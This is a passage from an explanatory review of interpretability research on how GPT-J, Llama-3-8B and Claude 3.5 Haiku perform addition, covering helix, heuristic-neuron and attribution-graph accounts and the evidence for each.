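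They attribute the errors instead to the last step, which converts the helix into logits. GPT-J's logits for the possible answers have a strong wave of period 10, so when the answer is 95, the tokens 85 and 105 also get high logits. The logits also tend to decline as the numbers get larger. This bias towards small answers would explain why the model's answers are more often too low than too high, and why it struggles with large operands. But the errors could also arise earlier, while the MLPs are building the helix of the sum. Answering 85 instead of 95, for example, could come from a 36° error on the circle of period 100.

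### The step that nobody isolated

The main gap is in step three. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that layers 14 to 18 take in the operand helices and output the helix of the sum, but they could not isolate the calculation that connects them. They suppose that GPT-J uses the Clock's trigonometric identities.

A helix that fits the sum cannot confirm that GPT-J uses the Clock, because any method that produces 95 must leave something at the last token that depends on a + b. Even a table of memorised sums could give this fit if it produced a vector resembling the model's usual vector for 95, which already lies on a helix. The periodic neurons make a simple table unlikely, but they don't establish that the model uses the Clock either.

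The reason is that the identities multiply a coordinate of one operand by a coordinate of the other. A neuron's preactivation is a weighted sum, so until the model has combined the operands, it can contain a wave in a plus a wave in b, but not their product. Products can appear when the neuron applies its curve. If the curve were a square, for example, then (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² would contain the product xy. The formulas for GPT-J's neurons describe only what happens before the curve. And the same input is also what the Pizza algorithm needs, since

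cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 × cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

The right-hand side is twice the first coordinate of the Pizza's midpoint. A neuron that responds to one wave from each operand could therefore belong to either algorithm. Comparing sums whose operands differ by 5, such as 31 + 36, could distinguish the two in GPT-J. Those operands are opposite each other on the circle of period 10, so the Pizza's signal should vanish there, but the Clock's should not.

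The distinction is now in dispute even in toy models. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and analysed the preactivations of each group together. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding the two operands' positions on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks run the same algorithm, and that the Clock in its pure form is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This is hard to reconcile with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between the two networks, and it concerns addition modulo 59, not GPT-J. But if it is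 right, finding circles and a correct sum in a model is even weaker evidence of how the model computes the sum than it seemed.

In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) has since traced the missing step largely to 28 neurons in one layer.

### A weaker fit in Llama-3.1-8B

Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix of the sum as evidence that all three of their models use the Clock. The results for Pythia-6.9B resemble those for GPT-J. In Llama-3.1-8B, which adds best of the three, the helix describes the operands well, and patching it in clearly affects the answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark write in a post about the work that the helix of the sum is "a considerably worse fit" at Llama's last token, so Llama provides the weakest support for the most important part of their account.

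"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that Llama's gated MLPs may lead it to use other methods, but does not test this. It is not obvious why gating would have that effect, since a gate multiplies two readings of the residual stream and the Clock's identities require multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark think language models probably combine several methods of addition, and the Clock may be only one of them. Models of other sizes may learn different methods, and a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which receives 36 as a 3 and a 6, needs an additional way to combine the digits. They also point to the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model they studied themselves. Some of these neurons respond to the operands in patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not see in GPT-J.

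## Llama-3-8B: many neurons with simple rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's neurons as combinations of waves. Nikankin and colleagues, who worked mainly on Llama-3-8B, instead described neurons by the problems that activate them. Unlike Kantamneni and Tegmark, they concluded that the model has no single procedure for arithmetic and relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers slightly more likely. Their main example is "226 − 68 =", where the rules together make 158 the most likely answer.

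With operands from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token, Llama-3-8B gets 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 84 per cent of multiplications and 92 per cent of divisions (rounded down to a whole number). Nikankin and colleagues used 100 correctly answered problems per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

### From layers to neurons

The circuit's faithfulness is 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division, with an average of 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer, because a probe can read it from that layer on, just after attention heads have delivered the operands. The exact layer depends on the probe. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained one probe for all four operations, and its accuracy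 first passed 50 per cent at layer 19.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time. Very few had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer from 16 to 31, about 1.5 per cent of the total, and mean-ablated the others.

Each operation has a set of 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers). On average, two operations share 54 per cent of the distinct neurons in their combined sets, so Nikankin and colleagues analysed each operation separately.

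### What one neuron contributes

The key of neuron 12439 in layer 24 matches subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and the neuron's value vector raises the logits of tokens in that range. Ignoring the rescaling that the model applies before its output, the neuron's effect on one answer is

boost to 158 = (activation on "226 − 68 =") × (logit of 158 in the neuron's value vector)

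The neuron gives 157 and 159 a similar boost, so it cannot identify the answer by itself.

Nikankin and colleagues call a rule like this a direct heuristic, because the neuron responds to both operands and raises the logits of answers that fit. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand, and its value vector often contains information for later layers to use. Neuron 360 in layer 16, for example, is active when the second operand ends in 8, as 68 does. The tokens it raises most include 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with the answer.

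The researchers looked through activation patterns by eye and settled on a handful of types:

| Type | Condition | Example (layer, neuron) | Tokens raised most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand range | an operand lies in an interval | 16, 10226: an operand is at most 100 (addition) | 922, 169, 322 |
| Result range | the answer lies in an interval | 31, 9208: the answer is 240 to 270 (addition) | 254, 255, 253 |
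| Remainder | an operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | 29, 1647: the answer is divisible by 8 (subtraction) | 192, 384, 288 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places | 31, 2919: the answer's tens digit is 6 (addition) | 164, 163, 464 |
| Repeated operands | the operands are equal | 30, 8806: a number minus itself (subtraction) | 0, 000, 006 |

Division has a further type, in which a neuron raises two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

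The types overlap. The neuron in the result-range row also has the labels "250 to 300" and "tens digit 5", and the tokens it raises most are the numbers from 250 to 259. "Answers in the 250s" would describe it better than any of its three labels.

### How weak rules can single out 158

Suppose that four direct rules apply to 226 − 68, and that each adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits it. These rules and weights are invented, but all four are of types that Nikankin and colleagues found:

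| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit 5 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule fits 31 of the numbers from 0 to 999, the second fits 100, the third 500 and the fourth 200. The only number that fits all four is 158. Its logit is 1 higher than those of the next most probable numbers, which makes it only 2.7 times as probable as each of them. If three neurons followed each rule, the difference would be 3 and the ratio about 20.

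The method can fail if the neurons for the tens digit stay inactive. In this example, 158, 168 and 178 would then tie, and a small bias elsewhere in the model could produce an error of exactly 10.

### Sorting 3,200 neurons

To label neurons systematically, Nikankin and colleagues compared each one with each possible rule:

1. They recorded the neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300 that gives a usable answer.
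2. For a direct rule, they multiplied each activation by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct answer. For an indirect rule, they used the activation alone.
3. They listed all the problems that fit the rule. Call their number k.
4. They listed the k problems with the highest values from step 2.
5. They divided the number of problems on both lists by k. If the result was at least 0.6, the neuron received the label.

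For example, the rule "the second operand ends in 8" covers 4,440 of the 45,451 subtractions with operands up to 300 and no negative answer. A neuron receives this label if at least 2,664 of its top 4,440 problems fit the rule. If the neuron were unrelated to last digits, about a tenth of them would fit.

This method gave at least one label to 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers inspected the remaining neurons but could not identify clear patterns.

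The coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because the threshold doesn't account for chance. Half of all additions have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 0.5 on that rule, and a weak association could raise the score to 0.6. There are also many rules to try, since the divisors that Nikankin and colleagues included allow 83 different remainders for each operand and for the answer. They had no true labels to check against, so they chose 0.6 by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand.

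Step 2 can also label a neuron by the answers it promotes rather than the conditions that activate it. For example, a neuron that promotes tokens ending in 8 can score highly on problems whose answers end in 8, even if its activation depends mostly on something else.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories by what people can recognise, and that a model may divide up the problem differently. They also note that a model with single-digit tokens might give different results.

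### Removing the neurons for a rule

If the labels are right, removing the neurons labelled with a rule should mainly reduce accuracy on problems that fit that rule. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered problems that fit it and 100 that did not, then set the activations of all neurons with that label to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fit the rule, and usually fell less on the others.

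Most answers stayed correct when all the neurons for one rule were removed, and Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons are inactive on many of the problems that fit their rule, so removing them doesn't affect those problems. Each problem also involves several types of rule, and the remaining rules can still rank the right answer first.

In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove for one problem at a time. For 226 − 68, for example, they listed the rules that fit 226, 68 or the answer, 158, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. The same was true in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and the effect was stronger in Llama-3-70B than in the two older models.

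These experiments are good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for particular problems. They are weaker evidence that the model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove. Removing the neurons that promote 158 should make 158 less likely under almost any account of arithmetic.

### Wrong answers

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the model's mistakes. Too few rules might apply to a problem, or the neurons for the applicable rules might do too little to promote the right answer. They compared 50 problems that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. However, these neurons together raised the correct answer's logit slightly less on those problems, which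 is consistent with the second.

This comparison doesn't explain much. A wrong answer means that the correct token's logit was too low relative to another token's, so some shortfall is expected. The comparison also doesn't show why the model gave a particular wrong answer. To explain an answer of 168 instead of 158, researchers would need to know what raised the logit for 168. The cause might lie outside the circuit, because they built the circuit from correct answers alone.

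Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits repeat the full model's mistakes, counting a match only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer. Their main test was a language task for GPT-2 small, in which the model reads that Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and that Courtney gave a bone to someone, and should name Sara. The researchers mean-ablated everything outside each circuit. The four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong.

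The errors that the circuits failed to reproduce came partly from components they left out. Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 63 more combinations of an attention head and a token position to one circuit. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors in a new test set, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

They also tested two-digit subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B, which got 944 of 1,000 problems right. Faithfulness averaged 0.995 across circuits of different sizes. But with so few errors, this average is weak evidence of whether the circuits reproduce them. The 56 errors are also a small sample, and the researchers could match only 20 of them with correct answers that the model gave with similar confidence. They left out addition because the model made only seven errors on it.

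The subtraction circuits consist of connections between components, not of heuristic neurons, so the results do not directly test Nikankin and colleagues' account. But they show that a circuit can be highly faithful and still fail to explain errors. Neither team tested whether the heuristic neurons reproduce Llama-3-8B's specific wrong answers.

### The same neurons in words and code

Nikankin and colleagues wrote their problems in symbols. If the neurons they found do arithmetic in general, they should also be active when the same calculation appears in a story or a program. In GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 values in an MLP's output by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 were the same for problems in numerals and problems in number words. Between arithmetic and a task of retrieving a number without calculating, the overlap was 22 to 23 per cent. An overlap of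 about 10 per cent would be expected by chance.

Naganna and colleagues examined this in more detail in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, using symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and declined as they included more, so the most important neurons tend to be shared, while less important ones are more specific to a format.

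These shared neurons matter in every format. When Naganna and colleagues mean-ablated all neurons from layer 16 on except the shared ones among the top 100 to 500 per layer, faithfulness for addition and subtraction stayed close to the full model's. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing only the shared neurons severely damaged performance, while removing an equal number of random ones had little effect.

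The team then took calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the wrong answers, even when they considered only about 50 top-ranked neurons per layer. For multiplication, it corrected 80 to 85 per cent. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

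Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. The experiment shows that the same neurons can produce the answer in either format. But copying activations from a successful run may simply have copied the answer. The original fault could still lie earlier, for example in how the model interprets a story, and change these neurons' activity as a result. Mamidanna and colleagues' results support this possibility, since their two-layer route for the operands worked for symbols but almost never for code or word problems.

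It is also less clear that each neuron follows the same rule in every format. Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' method and grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" and "operand digit pattern". They then compared the families assigned to each neuron in different formats. In this table, "same families" is the percentage of neurons whose families were identical in all three formats, and "overlap" is the number of families common to two formats divided by the number found in either:

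| Operation | Same families (%) | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9 | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5 | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1 | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8 | 0.67 |

All these figures are above chance, but in multiplication the neurons have so many labels that randomly shuffled families would overlap by 0.57. The neurons' roles are therefore similar across formats but often not identical.

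### How the rules develop in training

Llama's developers did not publish intermediate versions of the model, but Pythia's did. Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the first checkpoint that did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000, the last. The proportion of neurons that already had the same label as in the finished model rose gradually.

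Earlier versions also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their roles, but those that kept their roles to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at each stage. Removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a given problem reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the heuristics were the main mechanism from early on and did not replace a different one.

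The evidence begins only once the model can already do some arithmetic, so it cannot show how that ability first arose. The analysis would have missed any method that Pythia stopped using before step 23,000. Pythia is also a poor substitute for Llama, because even the fully trained model gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right with operands up to 300.

### Neither an algorithm nor memorisation?

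Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The case against memorised sums is strong, because neuron 12439's rule covers 4,216 different subtractions with operands up to 300, and no neuron in the published examples represents only one problem. But Nikankin and colleagues still regard each rule as memorised, in the sense that the model's weights associate a pattern with a set of answers.

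The case that Llama-3-8B does not use an algorithm is weaker. One argument is that the model makes mistakes, which a robust algorithm would not. But a network can follow a definite procedure imprecisely, or follow one that covers only some cases. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network had a clear procedure for carrying, yet it failed when a carry had to cascade across too many digits.

Nikankin and colleagues also describe the rules as an unordered collection, but the neurons that implement their indirect heuristics supply information to later layers, which suggests some order. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) similarly reports that neurons in lower layers activate neurons in higher ones, and that both groups raise the probability of the final prediction.

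A more basic problem is that a label such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" does not explain how the neuron comes to respond to that range before the model has produced an answer. Most of the labels have this problem, since 79 per cent of the 2,304 that Naganna and colleagues assigned to the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B for symbolic sums concern the result. Whatever makes these neurons respond to the result does much of the arithmetic, and it could be a systematic procedure.

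Simple neurons can also be parts of an organised calculation. The four rules in the invented example combine an approximate size with remainders, much as GPT-2 XL does in Zhou and colleagues' account. In Nanda and colleagues' toy model, most individual neurons respond to simple waves, and a reader could not tell from a list of those responses that the network as a whole adds angles.

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that Llama-3-8B may have separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. To test this, the researchers ran 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. Across 200 pairs of additions without carries, replacing the units group's activations produced the expected mixed answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the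 tens group and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds group.

In this account, some heuristics are part of computing a single digit. Neuron 2705 in layer 23 is a range heuristic that responds to answers from 900 to 999. These are also the answers whose hundreds digit is 9, and the neuron belongs to the hundreds group. Similarly, neuron 136 in layer 19 responds to even answers and belongs to the units group. The comparison rests on a small set of neurons that the researchers inspected by eye, and *Modular Arithmetic* presents it as preliminary. The groups are also far less selective than the heuristic circuit, since together they include about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer.

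Nikankin and colleagues' results therefore show that many neurons with partial, overlapping roles produce Llama-3-8B's answers, but they do not rule out that those neurons carry out an algorithm together. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found addition neurons that fall into groups by period, which suggests that some heuristics and Fourier features may be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

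## Claude 3.5 Haiku: 36 + 59 by two parallel paths

Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons in Llama-3-8B that respond to properties of the answer, but they did not trace the connections that feed into those neurons. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers that trace such connections for 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) presents the method and most of the results on addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) adds evidence from other kinds of text.

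Both papers examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. It correctly answers every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers conclude that it estimates the sum and works out the last digit in parallel, then combines the two.

### From neurons to an attribution graph

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs with a much larger number of units, called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

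feature activations: a(l) = f( E(l) × x(l) )

reconstructed MLP output at layer l = Σ over k = 1 to l of D(k→l) × a(k)

Here x is the residual stream, E contains the pattern each feature detects, and D contains the vector each feature adds. The function f sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors, and it also penalises feature activity so that few features are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

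To study a single prompt, the researchers add whatever the transcoder missed back in as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that every head attends exactly where it did in the original run, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The resulting network gives the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

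influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's input, before the threshold is applied, is the sum of the influences on it. To use invented numbers, if a feature for "the sum ends in 5" received 3 from a feature for "6 plus 9", 0.5 from error terms and −1 from everything else, its input would be 2.5.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the parts that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which account for about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

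### Operand plots

Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could do better, because they could test every two-digit sum. They ran all 10,000 prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=" and recorded each feature's activation at "=". An operand plot shows these values on a 100 × 100 grid, with one operand along each side. The shape of the active region shows what the feature responds to:

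| Shape | Type of feature | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical bands | Add function | add _9 | an operand ends in 9 |
| Regular grid of points | Lookup table, last digits | _6 + _9 | one operand ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Blurred patch | Lookup table, size | ~36 + ~60 | one operand is near 36, the other near 60 |
| Diagonal bands | Sum | sum = _5 | the sum ends in 5 |

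In these labels, "_" stands for any digit and "~" means "approximately". The bands for sums are diagonal because the sum stays the same when one operand rises by 1 and the other falls by 1.

An ideal "_6 + _9" feature would be active on 200 of the 10,000 squares, and an ideal "sum = _5" feature on 1,000, including all of those 200. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary text because a number ending in 5 follows in both cases. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature, and discovered the error from the operand plots.

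### The route to 95

The simplified graph for 36 + 59 has five stages:

1. At the operands' own tokens, features represent each number, its last digit and its approximate size. For 36, these include "36", "_6" and "~30".
2. At "=", add-function features such as "add _9" and "add ~57" represent what the model has to add.
3. Lookup-table features combine the two operands. "_6 + _9" handles the last digits, and "~36 + ~60" and the rougher "~40 + ~50" handle size.
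4. Sum features represent properties of the result, namely "sum = _5" and "sum ~92".
5. These combine to activate "sum = _95", a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and to raise the logit of the token 95.

Ameisen and colleagues describe three paths rather than two. Two of them estimate the size of the sum, one through low-precision features and the other through medium-precision features, and the third gives the exact last digit.

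Interpreting "sum = _95" also requires the estimate, since 96 + 99 = 195 ends in the same two digits. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

### When an estimate and a last digit are enough

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. So if the size path narrows the sum to the range from 88 to 97, the last digit settles the answer. The calculation also works if the model simply favours the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. The estimate must then be less than 5 away from the true sum:

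| Estimate | Distance from 85 | Distance from 95 | Distance from 105 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 95 |
| 92 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 15 | tie |
| 88 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 85 |

An estimate of 88 would produce an error of exactly 10, the most common kind of numerical error in GPT-J.

This method does not need a separate carry, but it does need more than the operands' tens digits. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties is between 80 and 98, so a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 95. For example, 31 + 54 is 85, while 36 + 59 is 95. To distinguish them, the size path has to represent that 36 and 59 are both in the upper half of their tens. If it places each operand within 2 of its true value, the estimate is at most 4 off, which is close enough to choose 95 over 85. If it can be wrong by 3 on each operand, the estimate can be 6 off, and the method may fail.

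Ameisen and colleagues also built attribution graphs for 18L, a smaller research model with 18 layers. It has similar families of addition features, but they are less precise. The model gets 98.6 per cent of the sums right, and the researchers suggest that the imprecision may explain the difference in accuracy from Haiku.

### Why the last digit needs a table

It might seem simpler for a "sum = _5" feature to read the operands directly. A feature cannot do this in one step, because it adds up its inputs before applying the threshold. If its input is u(a) + v(b), where u and v are the contributions of the two operands, then

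input(6, 9) + input(4, 1) = input(6, 1) + input(4, 9)

A "sum = _5" feature has to be active on both 6 + 9 and 4 + 1. But if its inputs for both are above the threshold, its input for at least one of 6 + 1 and 4 + 9 must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum ending in 7 or 3. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A lookup-table feature gets around the constraint by responding to one combination of digits. Suppose a 6 in the first operand and a 9 in the second each contribute 1, every other digit contributes 0, and the threshold is 1.5. Then 6 + 9 reaches 2 and activates the feature, while 6 + 1 and 4 + 9 reach only 1. A feature in a later layer can combine the outputs of "_6 + _9", "_4 + _1", "_8 + _7" and similar features to respond to any sum ending in 5.

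Lindsey and colleagues report that the "_6 + _9" feature responds to the operands in either order. By the same argument, a feature that took the operands directly as input and responded to both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would also respond to 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Some of the add-function features respond when either operand meets a condition, which could solve this problem one step earlier.

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two operands into a sum. In Haiku, the proposed mechanism for that step is the lookup-table features, which use stored combinations instead of multiplying coordinates as the Clock algorithm does. The two accounts may still describe the same calculation. Ameisen and colleagues see their rough and exact features as low- and high-precision versions of what Kantamneni and Tegmark found. But Ameisen and colleagues also found features that waves cannot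 describe, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95.

The transcoder itself might cause some of the table-like appearance. Each of its features applies a threshold to a sum, and training keeps most features inactive, so the transcoder might split a smooth calculation on circles into separate pieces. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some of the less important periodic features may be artefacts.

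### Suppressing parts of the graph

The attribution graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation and measured the effect on other features and on the answer:

| Suppressed group | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| _6 | 98 |
| _9 | 91 |
| _6 + _9 | spread over a range of about 5 numbers |
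| sum = _95 | spread over a wider range |

Suppressing "_6" or "_9" weakened all the later features on the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, including "sum ~92", so the answer stayed in the nineties but its last digit changed. Suppressing the size features "~30" and "~59" weakened the later size features but not the last-digit path.

The specific wrong digits are harder to explain. The answer 98 has the same last digit as 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. By that logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gives 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

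These results are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, but weaker evidence for each individual connection. The experiments keep attention patterns frozen and use the same weights as the graph, so a direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to appear. The effects further along and the change in the answer are more informative. The researchers often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

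### Connections across all two-digit sums

A graph for one prompt cannot show whether "_6 + _9" does the same job in 16 + 9 or 76 + 19. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues examined the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on the prompt. For two features s and t, they calculated

weight from s to t = (sum of the vectors s adds between the two layers) · (the pattern t looks for)

Many of these weights are misleading. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. The researchers therefore kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. For 18L, they published an interactive map of the connections between 2,931 such features.

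Their detailed example comes from Haiku and shows how the parts of the 36 + 59 graph fit into a larger system:

- "_6 + _9" also contributes to features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on, which probably become active only when the size features agree.
- "add _9" contributes to other entries in the last-digit table, such as "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9".
- "sum = _5" receives input from other combinations that end in 5.
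- "~36 + ~60" receives input from "add ~62" as well as from "add ~57".

Most of the connections in this restricted set made sense given the operand plots. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suggest replacing Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" with a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules about the operands feed into more complex rules about the result. This answers part of the objection that a label such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" does not explain the calculation. However, the weights cover only direct connections at a single token, so they do not show how attention brings the operands to "=".

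### Addition without a plus sign

Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active in many passages that contain no explicit sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contained five recognisable features from the graphs for simple sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0.

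Replacing the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This is stronger evidence than the suppression experiments because substituting a specific entry in the table produced the last digit of that entry's sum.

The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. One began at minute 6, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a financial table, at the entry $35,820 in a cost column. The previous entry was $26,880, and the costs rose by nearly $9,000 a month.

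In these passages, the model must first detect that addition is needed and identify the numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues did not explain how it does this.

Haiku can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step within one forward pass. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly predicts 27. The "4 + 5" features normally promote 9 as the answer, but here features that recognise the type of expression help to direct the result into the multiplication instead.

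### The model's explanation of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The attribution graph for the one-word answer contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the plain sum.

The reply correctly describes school addition but not the calculation in the graph. The "_6 + _9" feature corresponds to part of the reply, but no step in the graph adds 3, 5 and a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different learning processes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its own method of adding during training without relying on such explanations. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

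### Errors, attention and other models

The transcoder leaves 21.7 per cent of Haiku's MLP activity unexplained, by the researchers' normalised measure of error. The graph can include the missing part as error terms but cannot explain it. The replacement network may also produce the right activity by a different mechanism from Haiku's. When Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to both 18L and its replacement, the responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

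Addition is an unusually favourable case for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The main graph covers only one sum, although the weights suggest that its structure is more general.

Freezing attention hides why the token "=" attends to 36 and 59. This matters less for a plain sum, where most of the interesting work happens after the operands arrive, than for a question such as whether 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to such cases. A head's attention from one token to another depends on a score, which they split into contributions from pairs of features:

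score = Σ over i, j of a(i) × a(j) × w(i, j) + bias and error terms

Here i is a feature at the token that attends, j is a feature at the token that receives attention, and w measures how well the head matches them.

When Haiku judged whether "18+5=23" was true, features at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with features for the second operand. One set of attention heads attended more strongly to the second operand when it was 5, and another set did when it was 6, which makes the equation false. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum and then compared it with 23. Haiku may therefore check a sum differently from how it produces an answer.

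Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic has not published the model's weights. They can build similar graphs for open models, though training the transcoders takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Tools that include attention are also available. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for interpretability research, announced one from a group called OpenMOSS.

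Studies of open models using other methods independently support the addition results. Many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe in Llama-3-8B resemble Haiku's add-function and sum features, and respond to similar conditions on size and remainders. But none of their published categories is a condition on the last digits of both operands at once, so their results do not show whether Llama-3-8B has an equivalent of the "_6 + _9" feature.

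## Llama-3.1-8B: one addition mechanism for numbers, months and weekdays

The closely related Llama-3.1-8B does have neurons that respond to a combination of remainders, one from each operand. Feucht and colleagues found them while studying how the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They conclude that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for "6 + 8 =", and later converts 14 to February.

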